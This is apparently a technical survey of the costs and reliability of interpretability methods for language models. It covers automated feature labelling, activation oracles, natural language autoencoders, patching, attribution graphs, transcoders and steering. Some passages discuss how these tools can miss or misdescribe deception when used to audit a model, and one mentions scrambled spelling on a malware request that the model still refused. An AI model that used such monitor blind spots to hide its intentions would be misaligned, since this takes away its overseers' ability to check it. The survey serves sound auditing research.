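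The wording of a label varies with the examples used to generate it, which makes it hard to notice that two features do the same thing. Boggust and colleagues generated five descriptions per feature, each from a different sample of examples. One standard method never produced the same description twice. Their method, which makes the language model write descriptions in a small formal language with separate symbols for exact words, word families and topics, gave identical descriptions 34% of the time. On GPT-2, however, its score for recognising activating passages was 0.81 instead of 0.86.

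### Checking the descriptions

A description can sound convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test it on texts that the labelling model didn't see. In simulation, the older method, a language model predicts from the description how strongly the feature activates on every token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. Paulo and colleagues replaced this with simpler tests. In detection, the language model predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature activates on them. Embedding scoring needs only a small model, which turns the description and the passages into vectors so that their similarity can be measured.

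The table scales reported prices to a million features, assuming 100 test passages per feature for the scoring methods. Most of the prices date from 2024 or 2025, so the ratios between them will probably stay accurate longer than the dollar amounts.

| Task | Cheaper model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One description per feature | $200 (GPT-4o mini) | $3,400 (GPT-4o) |
| Embedding score | $500 (embedding model) | – |
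| Detection score | $5,900 (Llama 70B) | $55,000 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Fuzzing score | $6,800 (Llama 70B) | $62,000 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 (Llama 70B) | $315,000 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Simulation, token by token | $187,000 (Llama 70B) | $2.2 million (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Paulo and colleagues also put their own cost at $200 per million descriptions, which looks too low for their method. The 40 passages alone come to 1,280 tokens per feature, which would cost about $440 per million features at the token price their scoring figures are based on.

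Training a million-feature dictionary on the example model's activations takes about 270 GPU-hours, or $820, by the formula in the section on training. Fuzzing every description would cost eight times as much. A team that only needs to know the average quality of its labels can score a random sample, which would cost about $7 for 1,000 features.

The cheaper methods vary in how well they agree with people. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. Fuzzing was cheaper than simulation and closer to human judgement. Embedding agreed least with people, so it is suited to a first rough selection.

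A high score on one test doesn't mean the label is right. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) examined descriptions of neurons in the chat version of the example model. The 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores did hardly better than the rest on the other measures, and did worse on purity, which measures whether a feature responds only to the concept in its label. A feature with low purity would give many false alarms if used to detect deception.

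Labels based on input texts can also miss what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. Features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects on the output. Anyone who chooses a feature for steering by its label should therefore check its effect by steering with it.

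Saving money on the model that does the checking is risky. Puri and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o on judging whether a passage contains a concept. Among passages that GPT-4o rated as clear cases, a 70-billion-parameter model agreed with it on 93% and a 3-billion-parameter model on 70%. Shortening the answers can do more damage. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) asked Claude to pick the odd one out of five examples for protein-model features they already understood. Claude was right 97% of the time with up to 512 tokens for its answer, but only 17% of the time with 16 tokens, which is no better than guessing.

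### Agents that test their own labels

An agent can improve a label by writing new texts that should or shouldn't activate the feature, running them through the model and revising the description. In an example from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the first description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responds to informal French.

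On 26 features, the agent made 13 calls to GPT-4o mini per feature instead of one. This raised the cost per feature from $0.0002 to $0.0061, which the paper reports as 34 times as much. At that rate, a million features would cost about $6,100. At three minutes each, they would take more than five years one at a time, or about 20 days with 100 agents in parallel. The paper estimates $0.12 per feature for a frontier model, but the real figure may be higher, because the same estimate gives only a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini.

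It is unclear how much better the labels are. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that one of the agent's revised descriptions beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with four revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the original came first nearly twice as often as expected by chance.

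Choosing the best of several descriptions probably still helps, because the agent tests each one against real activations. A fairer comparison would also give the simple method five attempts and pick the best using the same tests.

### Labelling fewer features

Reusing existing labels takes less compute and engineering work than generating new ones. Paulo and colleagues have published feature descriptions for several dictionaries, including dictionaries of 262,000 features each for the example model.

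When no labels exist, a researcher can first find the features relevant to the question and label only those. To study refusals, for instance, they could run a few hundred prompts that the model refuses and similar ones that it answers, then look for features that are active in only one group. Even with the agent, labelling the top 100 would cost 61 cents. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando automated this kind of search. For Romance languages, statistical tests picked out 2,453 candidate features, and a language model kept only 18 after checking whether they were specific enough.

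In another test, the same search recovered two of four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand in a small model that writes Python. It took less than two minutes, compared with about a day for the manual analysis. The search finds only what the prompts activate, so an auditor checking a model for unexpected features still needs labels for the whole dictionary.

A filter can remove unpromising features before a language model evaluates them. For Boltz-1, which predicts protein structure, Jedryszek and Crook selected features that reappear in dictionaries trained with other random seeds, expecting these to be easier to interpret. Only 17 of 141 features passed Claude's odd-one-out test, compared with nine of the 17 selected by the filter. This reduced the cost of finding one interpretable feature from $1.69 to $0.33.

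The filter requires two additional dictionaries, and according to the paper, training them would probably cost more than the $28.76 it takes to test all 141 features. For the example model, two more dictionaries with 65,536 features cost about $108 if the activations are already on disk. One-shot labels for the whole dictionary cost only $13, so a filter would cost more than it saves. Adding fuzzing raises the labelling cost to about $456, and a filter that keeps 12% of the features, as it did for Boltz-1, would cut about $400 from that.

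The filter also discarded interesting features, keeping only one of the five that marked functional sites in proteins, such as where zinc binds. Most features in Yeung's test on GPT-2 small didn't recur, so the same filter might remove most of a language model's dictionary.

A simpler filter did better. It kept features for which at least half of the active positions had the same amino acid (a building block of proteins). This selected 25 features, 14 of which passed, including four of the five for functional sites, and it needed only one dictionary. But Claude, the judge, also seemed to rely mainly on amino acids, so the filter may have predicted Claude's judgments instead of finding useful features. Jedryszek and Crook devised the filter after seeing the results on the same 141 features, and they call the comparison exploratory.

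### Training a model to describe activations

Some newer methods use no dictionary and instead train a language model to describe activations in words. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model receives activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this from narrow tasks, such as questions about a model's system prompt, to questions of any kind.

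An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small amount of extra training. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the training uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of additional ones. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, with one activation inserted at each.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the usual training data as a mix of conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in which the oracle predicts the text before or after a sequence of activations. A team trains the oracle once and can then ask it any number of questions. Each question takes about as much compute as asking the original model about a text of the same length.

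A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being asked questions about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description takes the place of the features in a sparse autoencoder. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions are poor at first and become more informative during training.

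Training was unstable when both models began as exact copies of the model under study, so the team first trained them on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. Generating the summaries adds to the one-time cost, and training on them means the verbalizer starts out as a text summariser.

The main training computation takes about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per activation if each description has 100 tokens and both models are the size of the example model. Generating a description takes 2N FLOP per token, and training each of the two models on it takes 6N per token. A dictionary with 65,536 features needs about 1/3,500 as much compute per activation. If the team trains all the weights at 32-bit precision, the two models and their training state take up 256 GB of memory, more than three H100s can hold.

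A team may not have to train an autoencoder for every model. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts trained autoencoders and links to the code for training others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of explained variance.

Each description then takes about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP. Because the verbalizer writes one token at a time, it may reach only a tenth of the speed assumed for prefill. At that speed, a GPU could produce about 90,000 descriptions per hour, for $33 per million. Labelling and fuzzing a dictionary with 65,536 features costs as much as about 14 million of these descriptions. Using a ready-made autoencoder is therefore much cheaper than labelling a new dictionary for an investigation of a few thousand activations. Describing every token of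 a text takes at least 100 times as much compute as processing it, whereas computing a dictionary's features at one layer adds about 3%.

### How far to trust the descriptions

A 100-token description makes several claims, and some may be false even if the general subject is right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a score based on reconstruction error can detect false claims. The true description scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than equally fluent descriptions containing one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

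These percentages show that a good reconstruction is weak evidence for any one claim in a description, because the reconstructor can identify the activation from the parts that are correct. If a description includes the claim that the model intends to deceive the user, an auditor needs to confirm it another way, for example with a probe or by steering. The percentages don't measure how often the verbalizer makes false claims.

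A correct description may also contain only what the auditor could have learned from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured a similar effect in a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor trained on the last 12 tokens of text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. The paper doesn't consider this a major problem at present, because the 12-token version did at least as well as the standard one in most tests.

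One check that takes little compute is to give an ordinary language model the same text and ask it the same question. If its answers are just as good, the activations have added nothing. The most useful test questions are about information stored in the model being interpreted that the text doesn't reveal, such as a fact learned in fine-tuning.

Oracles can also omit concepts that are present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles, and distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether the oracle can describe it. An oracle that reports no sign of deception may be unable to describe deception that is present. Before relying on such an answer, a team should test the oracle on activations from known cases of deception, which requires much the same labelled examples as training a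 probe.

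## Tracing causes inside the model

A model may not use all the information its activations contain. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change an activation and see whether the output changes, or estimate the effect. Estimates take very little compute. A GPU can rank all the neurons in the example model by their estimated effect on the output for one short prompt in a fraction of a second. An analyst needs much longer to turn the ranking into an explanation, and the most detailed method first requires a dictionary many times larger than the model.

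### Replacing activations one by one

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". Researchers run the model on both prompts, then repeat the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the model was using that activation to identify the city.

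Each patch requires a forward pass, which takes the example model about 4 milliseconds for a 100-token prompt if the researcher batches many patched copies together. The earlier figure of 13 seconds for the whole residual stream is based on this time.

These patches show where information matters, but not how it gets from one component to another. To trace its path, the researcher has to patch connections, changing only what one later component receives from one earlier component. Each layer of the example model has an MLP block and 32 attention heads, which are parts of the attention block that work in parallel. About 541,000 connections link these components. Testing all of them takes 36 minutes for one pair of prompts and 60 GPU-hours for a hundred pairs.

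A circuit is the set of connections that produces a behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues credit Conmy and colleagues with automating the search for circuits in 2023. Conmy's program patches connections recursively until it has isolated the ones that matter for a task, but each step takes a forward pass.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let m be the score under study, such as how strongly the model prefers Paris to Rome. If a is an activation from the first run and a′ is its counterpart from the second, a first-order expansion gives:

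m(a′) ≈ m(a) + ∇m(a) · (a′ − a)

The last term, the gradient times the change in the activation, estimates the effect of the patch. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each estimate then takes only a few thousand multiplications.

The table gives the GPU time for one pair of 100-token prompts with the example model. The last two rows show corrections to the basic method.

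| Method | Passes through the model | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the residual stream everywhere | 3,200 forward | 13 seconds |
| Patching every connection between heads and MLP blocks | 541,000 forward | 36 minutes |
| Patching every MLP neuron at every position | 46 million forward | 2 days |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.012 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 7 forward, 5 backward | 0.05 seconds |
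| AtP* | 2 forward, 33 backward | 0.14 seconds |

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which can cause large errors in attention. A head turns its attention scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to one. If there are two tokens and one scores 8 points higher, that token has a weight of 0.9997. A tiny change in the scores would hardly affect this weight, so the gradient is close to zero. If a patch lowers the difference by 10 points, the linear estimate predicts that the weight falls by 0.003, but it actually falls by 0.88. Attribution patching would therefore miss a patch that shifts most of the head's attention to the other token.

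Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. With five equally spaced points, the estimate in this example is 0.89. Each point needs another forward and backward pass, so the calculation takes about four times as long.

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, recomputes the attention weights with the patched values instead of relying on the gradient. It also addresses cancellation, which happens when an activation raises the score through one route and lowers it through another by nearly the same amount. A small error in either estimate can then make an important activation look irrelevant. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that the two routes don't always cancel.

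Researchers can check the strongest results with real patches. Checking the top 50 components takes a fifth of a second. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover a component the estimate missed.

### Finding circuits by regression

Gradient methods still need a backward pass for every prompt. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called CircuitLasso, which records activations during ordinary forward passes and then uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty sets most of the regression coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit.

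The team tested the method on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on one real language task. They measured error by counting the missing and extra connections in each circuit the method found.

| Method | Average errors | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| The same with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |

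CircuitLasso was three times as fast as integrated gradients and about as accurate. The two methods had the same error counts on 11 of the 16 small transformers. Four-fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missing connections. A nonlinear version made slightly fewer errors (2.84) but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one, so it was usually slower than integrated gradients.

The speed advantage was larger with SAE features. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated, then looked for gender-related features to remove. On Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and a patching-based method took 908, excluding the manual work of deciding which features relate to gender. After they removed the features, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time with CircuitLasso and 77.1% with the other method. The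 test used only one layer, so it shows that CircuitLasso selects features quickly but doesn't show whether it can trace a computation through a large model.

CircuitLasso finds components that vary together, which doesn't show that one causes the other. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. A researcher should therefore test the most important connections by patching them before relying on them.

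The regression also needs a lot of memory. With 65,536 features per layer, the 32-bit coefficients between two layers of the example model would take up 17 GB, and those between all pairs of layers would take up 8.5 TB. In practice, a researcher would have to choose a few layers or keep only the features that are active on the task.

### Dictionaries that span all layers

Neurons are hard to use in explanations because many respond to several unrelated concepts. SAE features are easier to interpret, but an SAE only reconstructs activations and doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. A transcoder helps because it uses sparse features to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input.

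With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the same concept often reappears in layer after layer. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" this way, they found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder can replace such a chain with one feature. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

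ŷ(ℓ) = the sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) f(k)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ, and f(k) contains the values of the features that read from layer k. For a similar analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

The shorter explanations require far more weights. A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices instead of L, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of matrices. The example model needs 528 instead of 32. With 65,536 features per layer, the transcoder would have about 150 billion weights, 19 times as many as the model. Training it would take about 2.4 terabytes of memory at 32-bit precision, the combined capacity of 30 H100s.

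If F is the total number of features, training takes about 6dF × [1 + (L + 1)/2] FLOP per token by the dense count. This formula agrees to within 6% with the estimates Ameisen and colleagues published for two open models, which assume that the GPUs reach half their peak speed. The last row applies the formula to the example model at 400 trillion FLOP per second, and all costs assume $3 per GPU-hour.

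| Model | Features | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $11,500 |
| Example model | 2.1 million | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 5,000 | $15,000 |

Training separate transcoders with the same number of features would take 570 GPU-hours for the example model, a ninth as much as the cross-layer transcoder. The difference is smaller at equal quality, because a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders matched or outperformed separate ones given the same training compute, depending on the measure.

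Training a transcoder for a small model takes very little compute. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens from GPT-2 small. By the formula, training took about 1.4 GPU-hours, though the transcoder has 27 times as many weights as the model.

Google used several methods to reduce the resources needed to train cross-layer transcoders for Gemma Scope 2. One was to use sparse kernels, which made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Ameisen and colleagues didn't use such kernels, but estimated that the kernels could reduce compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers. In the example, that would be a factor of 16 at most, leaving about 310 GPU-hours.

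Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights that have to fit in memory, so McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many processors and split the data as little as possible.

The team also started from SAEs it had already trained for single layers. SAEs at different layers learn similar features, so joining them directly would have produced many duplicates. To avoid this, the team worked through the layers in order and, whenever it selected a feature, ruled out the most similar features in later layers. Training began with many active features per token and reduced the number over 50,000 steps. In a related dictionary covering four layers, the decoder weights stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs had already learned much of what the dictionary needed.

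Even with these savings, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained dictionaries covering four layers. A full transcoder for the 62-layer model would need 1,953 decoder matrices, compared with 351 for the 26-layer, 1-billion-parameter model.

### From a transcoder to a graph

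A researcher with a trained transcoder can draw an attribution graph for any prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its connections show how strongly each node contributes to later ones. The graph also needs error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

The calculation holds the attention weights and the factors that rescale the model's activations at their values from the original run. With these fixed, the influence of one feature on another is linear, and a single backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming connections. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, or 23,500 for a 100-token prompt. The example model would need one backward pass for each, which would take at most 94 seconds in total and cost about 8 cents. Patching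 every connection separately would take about six days.

Longer prompts take much more compute. A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many active features, and every backward pass covers ten times as many tokens. A graph would therefore take up to 2.6 hours for a 1,000-token prompt and up to 11 days for a 10,000-token agent transcript. Each tenfold increase in length also multiplies the number of possible connections by a hundred. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes shorten the job by working backwards from the answer and expanding only the most influential nodes, but they still limited their evaluation to 260 short prompts because of the compute required.

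No one can read the full graph, so a program removes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the answer. The default settings remove about 90% of nodes and 99.8% of connections. On one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, stricter settings made the graph easier to read but left more of the computation unexplained:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
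| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

### What an analyst has to do

An analyst then works out what each remaining feature represents and groups features that do the same job. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked in every case. They also found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

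The analyst then tests the explanation by suppressing groups of features in the original model. The team says that understanding a graph takes "considerable time and effort" but doesn't say how many hours. At five minutes per feature, the 55 nodes above would take 4.6 hours, and a graph with 300 nodes would take 25 hours. These estimates are too high if the same feature appears at several positions or already has a good label. They also exclude the time spent grouping features and running the tests.

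Many of these hours don't lead to a satisfying explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If analysts spend 4.6 hours on every graph, each successful explanation takes about 18 hours, or $1,800 at $100 per hour. Eight such explanations cost about as much as training the example model's transcoder. An experienced team would spend less by abandoning unpromising graphs early.

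Some failures come from holding the attention weights fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked which of three options was the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model had copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct, because attention selects the option and the graph doesn't explain the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes some graphs essentially useless.

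Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behavior. The team scrambled the spelling of a request for password-stealing malware, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Transcoders are likely to have larger reconstruction errors on text that differs greatly from their training data, and safety researchers often need to study such text.

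Goodfire's experiment shows that tracing still requires considerable judgement even when researchers already know the circuit. The company used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. An earlier study had found neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote those after it. Goodfire selected up to 160 influential features automatically, then hand-picked a subset with clear meanings.

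Several of them did respond to large numbers. But the most influential feature for one of the answers promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could favour 62 even when the prompt gave 90. Another worked only for years from 6 to 14. An analyst who saw only this graph could easily mistake a feature that covers one narrow range for the model's general way of comparing numbers.

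An analyst who studied connections that hold for all prompts could use the same work to answer many questions. Ameisen and colleagues managed this for the addition of two numbers below 100, because they could test each feature on all 10,000 problems. Most of the connections made sense once they considered only features that were active on these problems. In general, however, the connections were hard to interpret, because many strongly connected features are never active together.

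### Do cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts?

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs without following the same steps. Lindsey and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which helped produce the answer, Austin. But a transcoder could instead learn an early Dallas feature that writes "Texas" into the middle layers and "Austin" into the late ones. Its reconstruction would be just as good, but the graph would show a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

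The training loss can favour such a shortcut because it penalises each active feature according to the length of its combined decoder vector. If a feature writes equally strongly to two layers, this vector is √2 (about 1.4) times as long as it would be for one layer. Two separate features, each writing to one layer, would incur twice the penalty of one. The advantage is even greater for strongly active features, because the penalty levels off.

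The same property that shortens chains of repeated features can therefore remove real intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with the Copenhagen prompt. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph left out this interaction, so the graph would be wrong if the original model worked that way. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it, since a shortcut makes reasoning look like recall.

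Requiring the transcoder to reproduce the MLP output at every layer, not just the final answer, rules out some false explanations. It doesn't rule out the Dallas shortcut, which produces the right output at each layer.

Experiments on the original model are better evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step in this case. But researchers can test only the steps that a graph shows, so they can miss a step that a shortcut in the graph leaves out.

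The intervention tests are also easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so only effects further along can show whether the graph is accurate. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layer ranges for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values to change the model's answer, which suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism.

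More systematic tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. In another test, the team disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way and compared the changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

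Separate transcoders had broadly similar scores in this last test, so they aren't a safe substitute, but they can still serve as a check. A set for the example model adds about 11% to the training compute. If the separate transcoders' graph contains a step that the cross-layer graph lacks, an analyst can patch the features in that step to see whether the original model uses them. Both graphs could still be wrong where they agree.

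### Training models to be readable

All these methods are meant to explain a model after it has been trained. Developers can instead put in the effort earlier, by training a model whose circuits are easier to read. OpenAI did this with weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

Most of the extra compute goes to multiplying by scattered zeros, which the hardware doesn't skip. If only one weight in a hundred is nonzero, a GPU using dense multiplication performs a hundred multiplications for each useful one. The model therefore takes as much compute per token as a dense model with the same dimensions, but has far fewer nonzero weights to store what it learns.

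In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit how many neurons are active instead of limiting the weights. Their main model, trained on simple children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, and only eight neurons per layer are active on any token. A language model described 100 neurons and then had to use its descriptions to recognise passages that activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing.

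The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep the probability of the model's answer at no less than 95% of its original value, and the median was 12. At five minutes per neuron, an analyst could examine 12 neurons in an hour.

Researchers can also use the model to test other interpretability tools, because its true components are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of its layers and compared the learned features with the real neurons. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. This supports using transcoders to trace circuits, but the comparison favours transcoders because the model's MLP blocks have almost the same design.

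To match the dense model's loss, the sparse model needed MLP blocks eight times as wide. Counted as dense layers, its layers therefore took 5.7 times as much training compute. In the team's fit, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only 2.3 times the width for the same loss.

If an eightfold widening were enough for the example model, it would have about 47 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Training it on the same text would take an additional 2.5 million GPU-hours and about $7.4 million, enough for nearly 500 cross-layer transcoders at the price above. Results from five-layer models trained on children's stories can't establish whether this widening would be enough at that scale, or whether the circuits would stay as small.

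## Steering a model

Steering changes a model's activations, as patching does, but to alter its behaviour rather than explain it. With the example model, a team can compute a steering vector in seconds and apply it with almost no extra compute. Most of the budget goes on finding a layer and a strength that work, because the team has to generate and score a set of answers for every setting it tries.

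### Computing the vector

Suppose a team wants the example model to admit uncertainty more often. It collects questions and gives each one two answers, one that admits doubt and one that bluffs. It then runs the model on all these texts and computes the vector from the activations on the answer tokens:

v = mean activation for doubt − mean activation for bluffing

When the model is in use, the team adds a multiple of this vector to each activation h at the chosen layer:

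h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A negative value should make the model bluff more.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used up to 1,000 pairs for each of seven tasks and found that 300 to 500 worked nearly as well. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used 72 examples of each kind to reproduce an older method. Existing datasets can supply the pairs. For multiple-choice tasks, Feng and colleagues made each pair by joining a question to its correct answer and to a wrong one. If no dataset covers the behaviour, a language model can write the answers. At the GPT-4o mini prices used earlier for labelling, 2,000 answers of 100 tokens would cost about 12 cents.

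Running the example model on 200,000 tokens takes about eight seconds and costs less than a cent. The same run gives the activations at every layer, so the team can get all 32 candidate vectors without running the model again.

This step takes longer in practice. Feng and colleagues took 14 minutes and 41 seconds to process 6,700 pairs for all seven tasks with Gemma 2 9B on an H100, at a cost of about 10 cents per task. They used a batch size of 1, which leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

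### Searching for a layer and a strength

A steering vector has no visible effect if its strength is too low, and if the strength is too high, the model brings up the concept everywhere and stops answering the question. Developers have to find the right strength by testing. Feng and colleagues' best strengths ranged from 8 to 100, depending on the task and the model. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so the same strength can be a large change at an early layer and a small one at a late layer.

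Results from one model may not apply to another. Jin and colleagues tested an older method at one layer and at all layers. Using all layers raised its score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.144 to 0.187 but lowered it on Gemma 2 9B from 0.270 to 0.161.

These scores come from AxBench, a steering benchmark in which GPT-4o mini gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

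A thorough search for the uncertainty vector might cover all 32 layers, the 11 strengths that Jin and colleagues tried for the older method, and 100 prompts:

32 × 11 × 100 = 35,200 answers

At 256 tokens each, that is about 9 million tokens. If the model generates 2,500 tokens per second, a tenth of its prefill speed, writing them takes one GPU-hour. The table is based on the assumptions that each judgement takes 600 input tokens and 50 output tokens, and that a person takes a minute to read an answer and costs $100 per hour.

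| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing vectors for all layers | 200,000 tokens | Less than $0.01 |
| Writing the answers | 9 million tokens | $3 |
| Judging each answer on three scales | 105,600 calls | $12.70 |
| Reading 50 answers at the best settings | 50 minutes | $83 |

The search accounts for about 99% of the computing bill, and the judge accounts for four-fifths of the search cost. Human reading costs more than the entire search, even though people read only one answer in 700.

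The estimate for writing the answers assumes a server that processes many requests at once. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured 10.3 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, a faster version of the H100. At that speed, writing the answers one by one would take 26 hours.

### Making the search smaller

A team can save most of this money by searching in two stages, if it allows for random variation in the scores. In Jin and colleagues' main test, scores for the same concept had a standard deviation of about 0.43 between prompts, so the average score has a standard error of about 0.14 over 10 prompts and about 0.04 over 100. Ten prompts are enough to rule out settings that fail, but not to choose between two good ones.

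1. Try every fourth layer at five strengths with 10 prompts each, which takes 400 answers.
2. Try three layers around the best one at five strengths with 100 prompts each, which takes 1,500 answers.
3. Test the winner on 100 new prompts. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck, so the score from the search will be too high.

This takes 2,000 answers and costs about 90 cents. It can miss a good setting if only a narrow range of layers works and the first stage skips that range.

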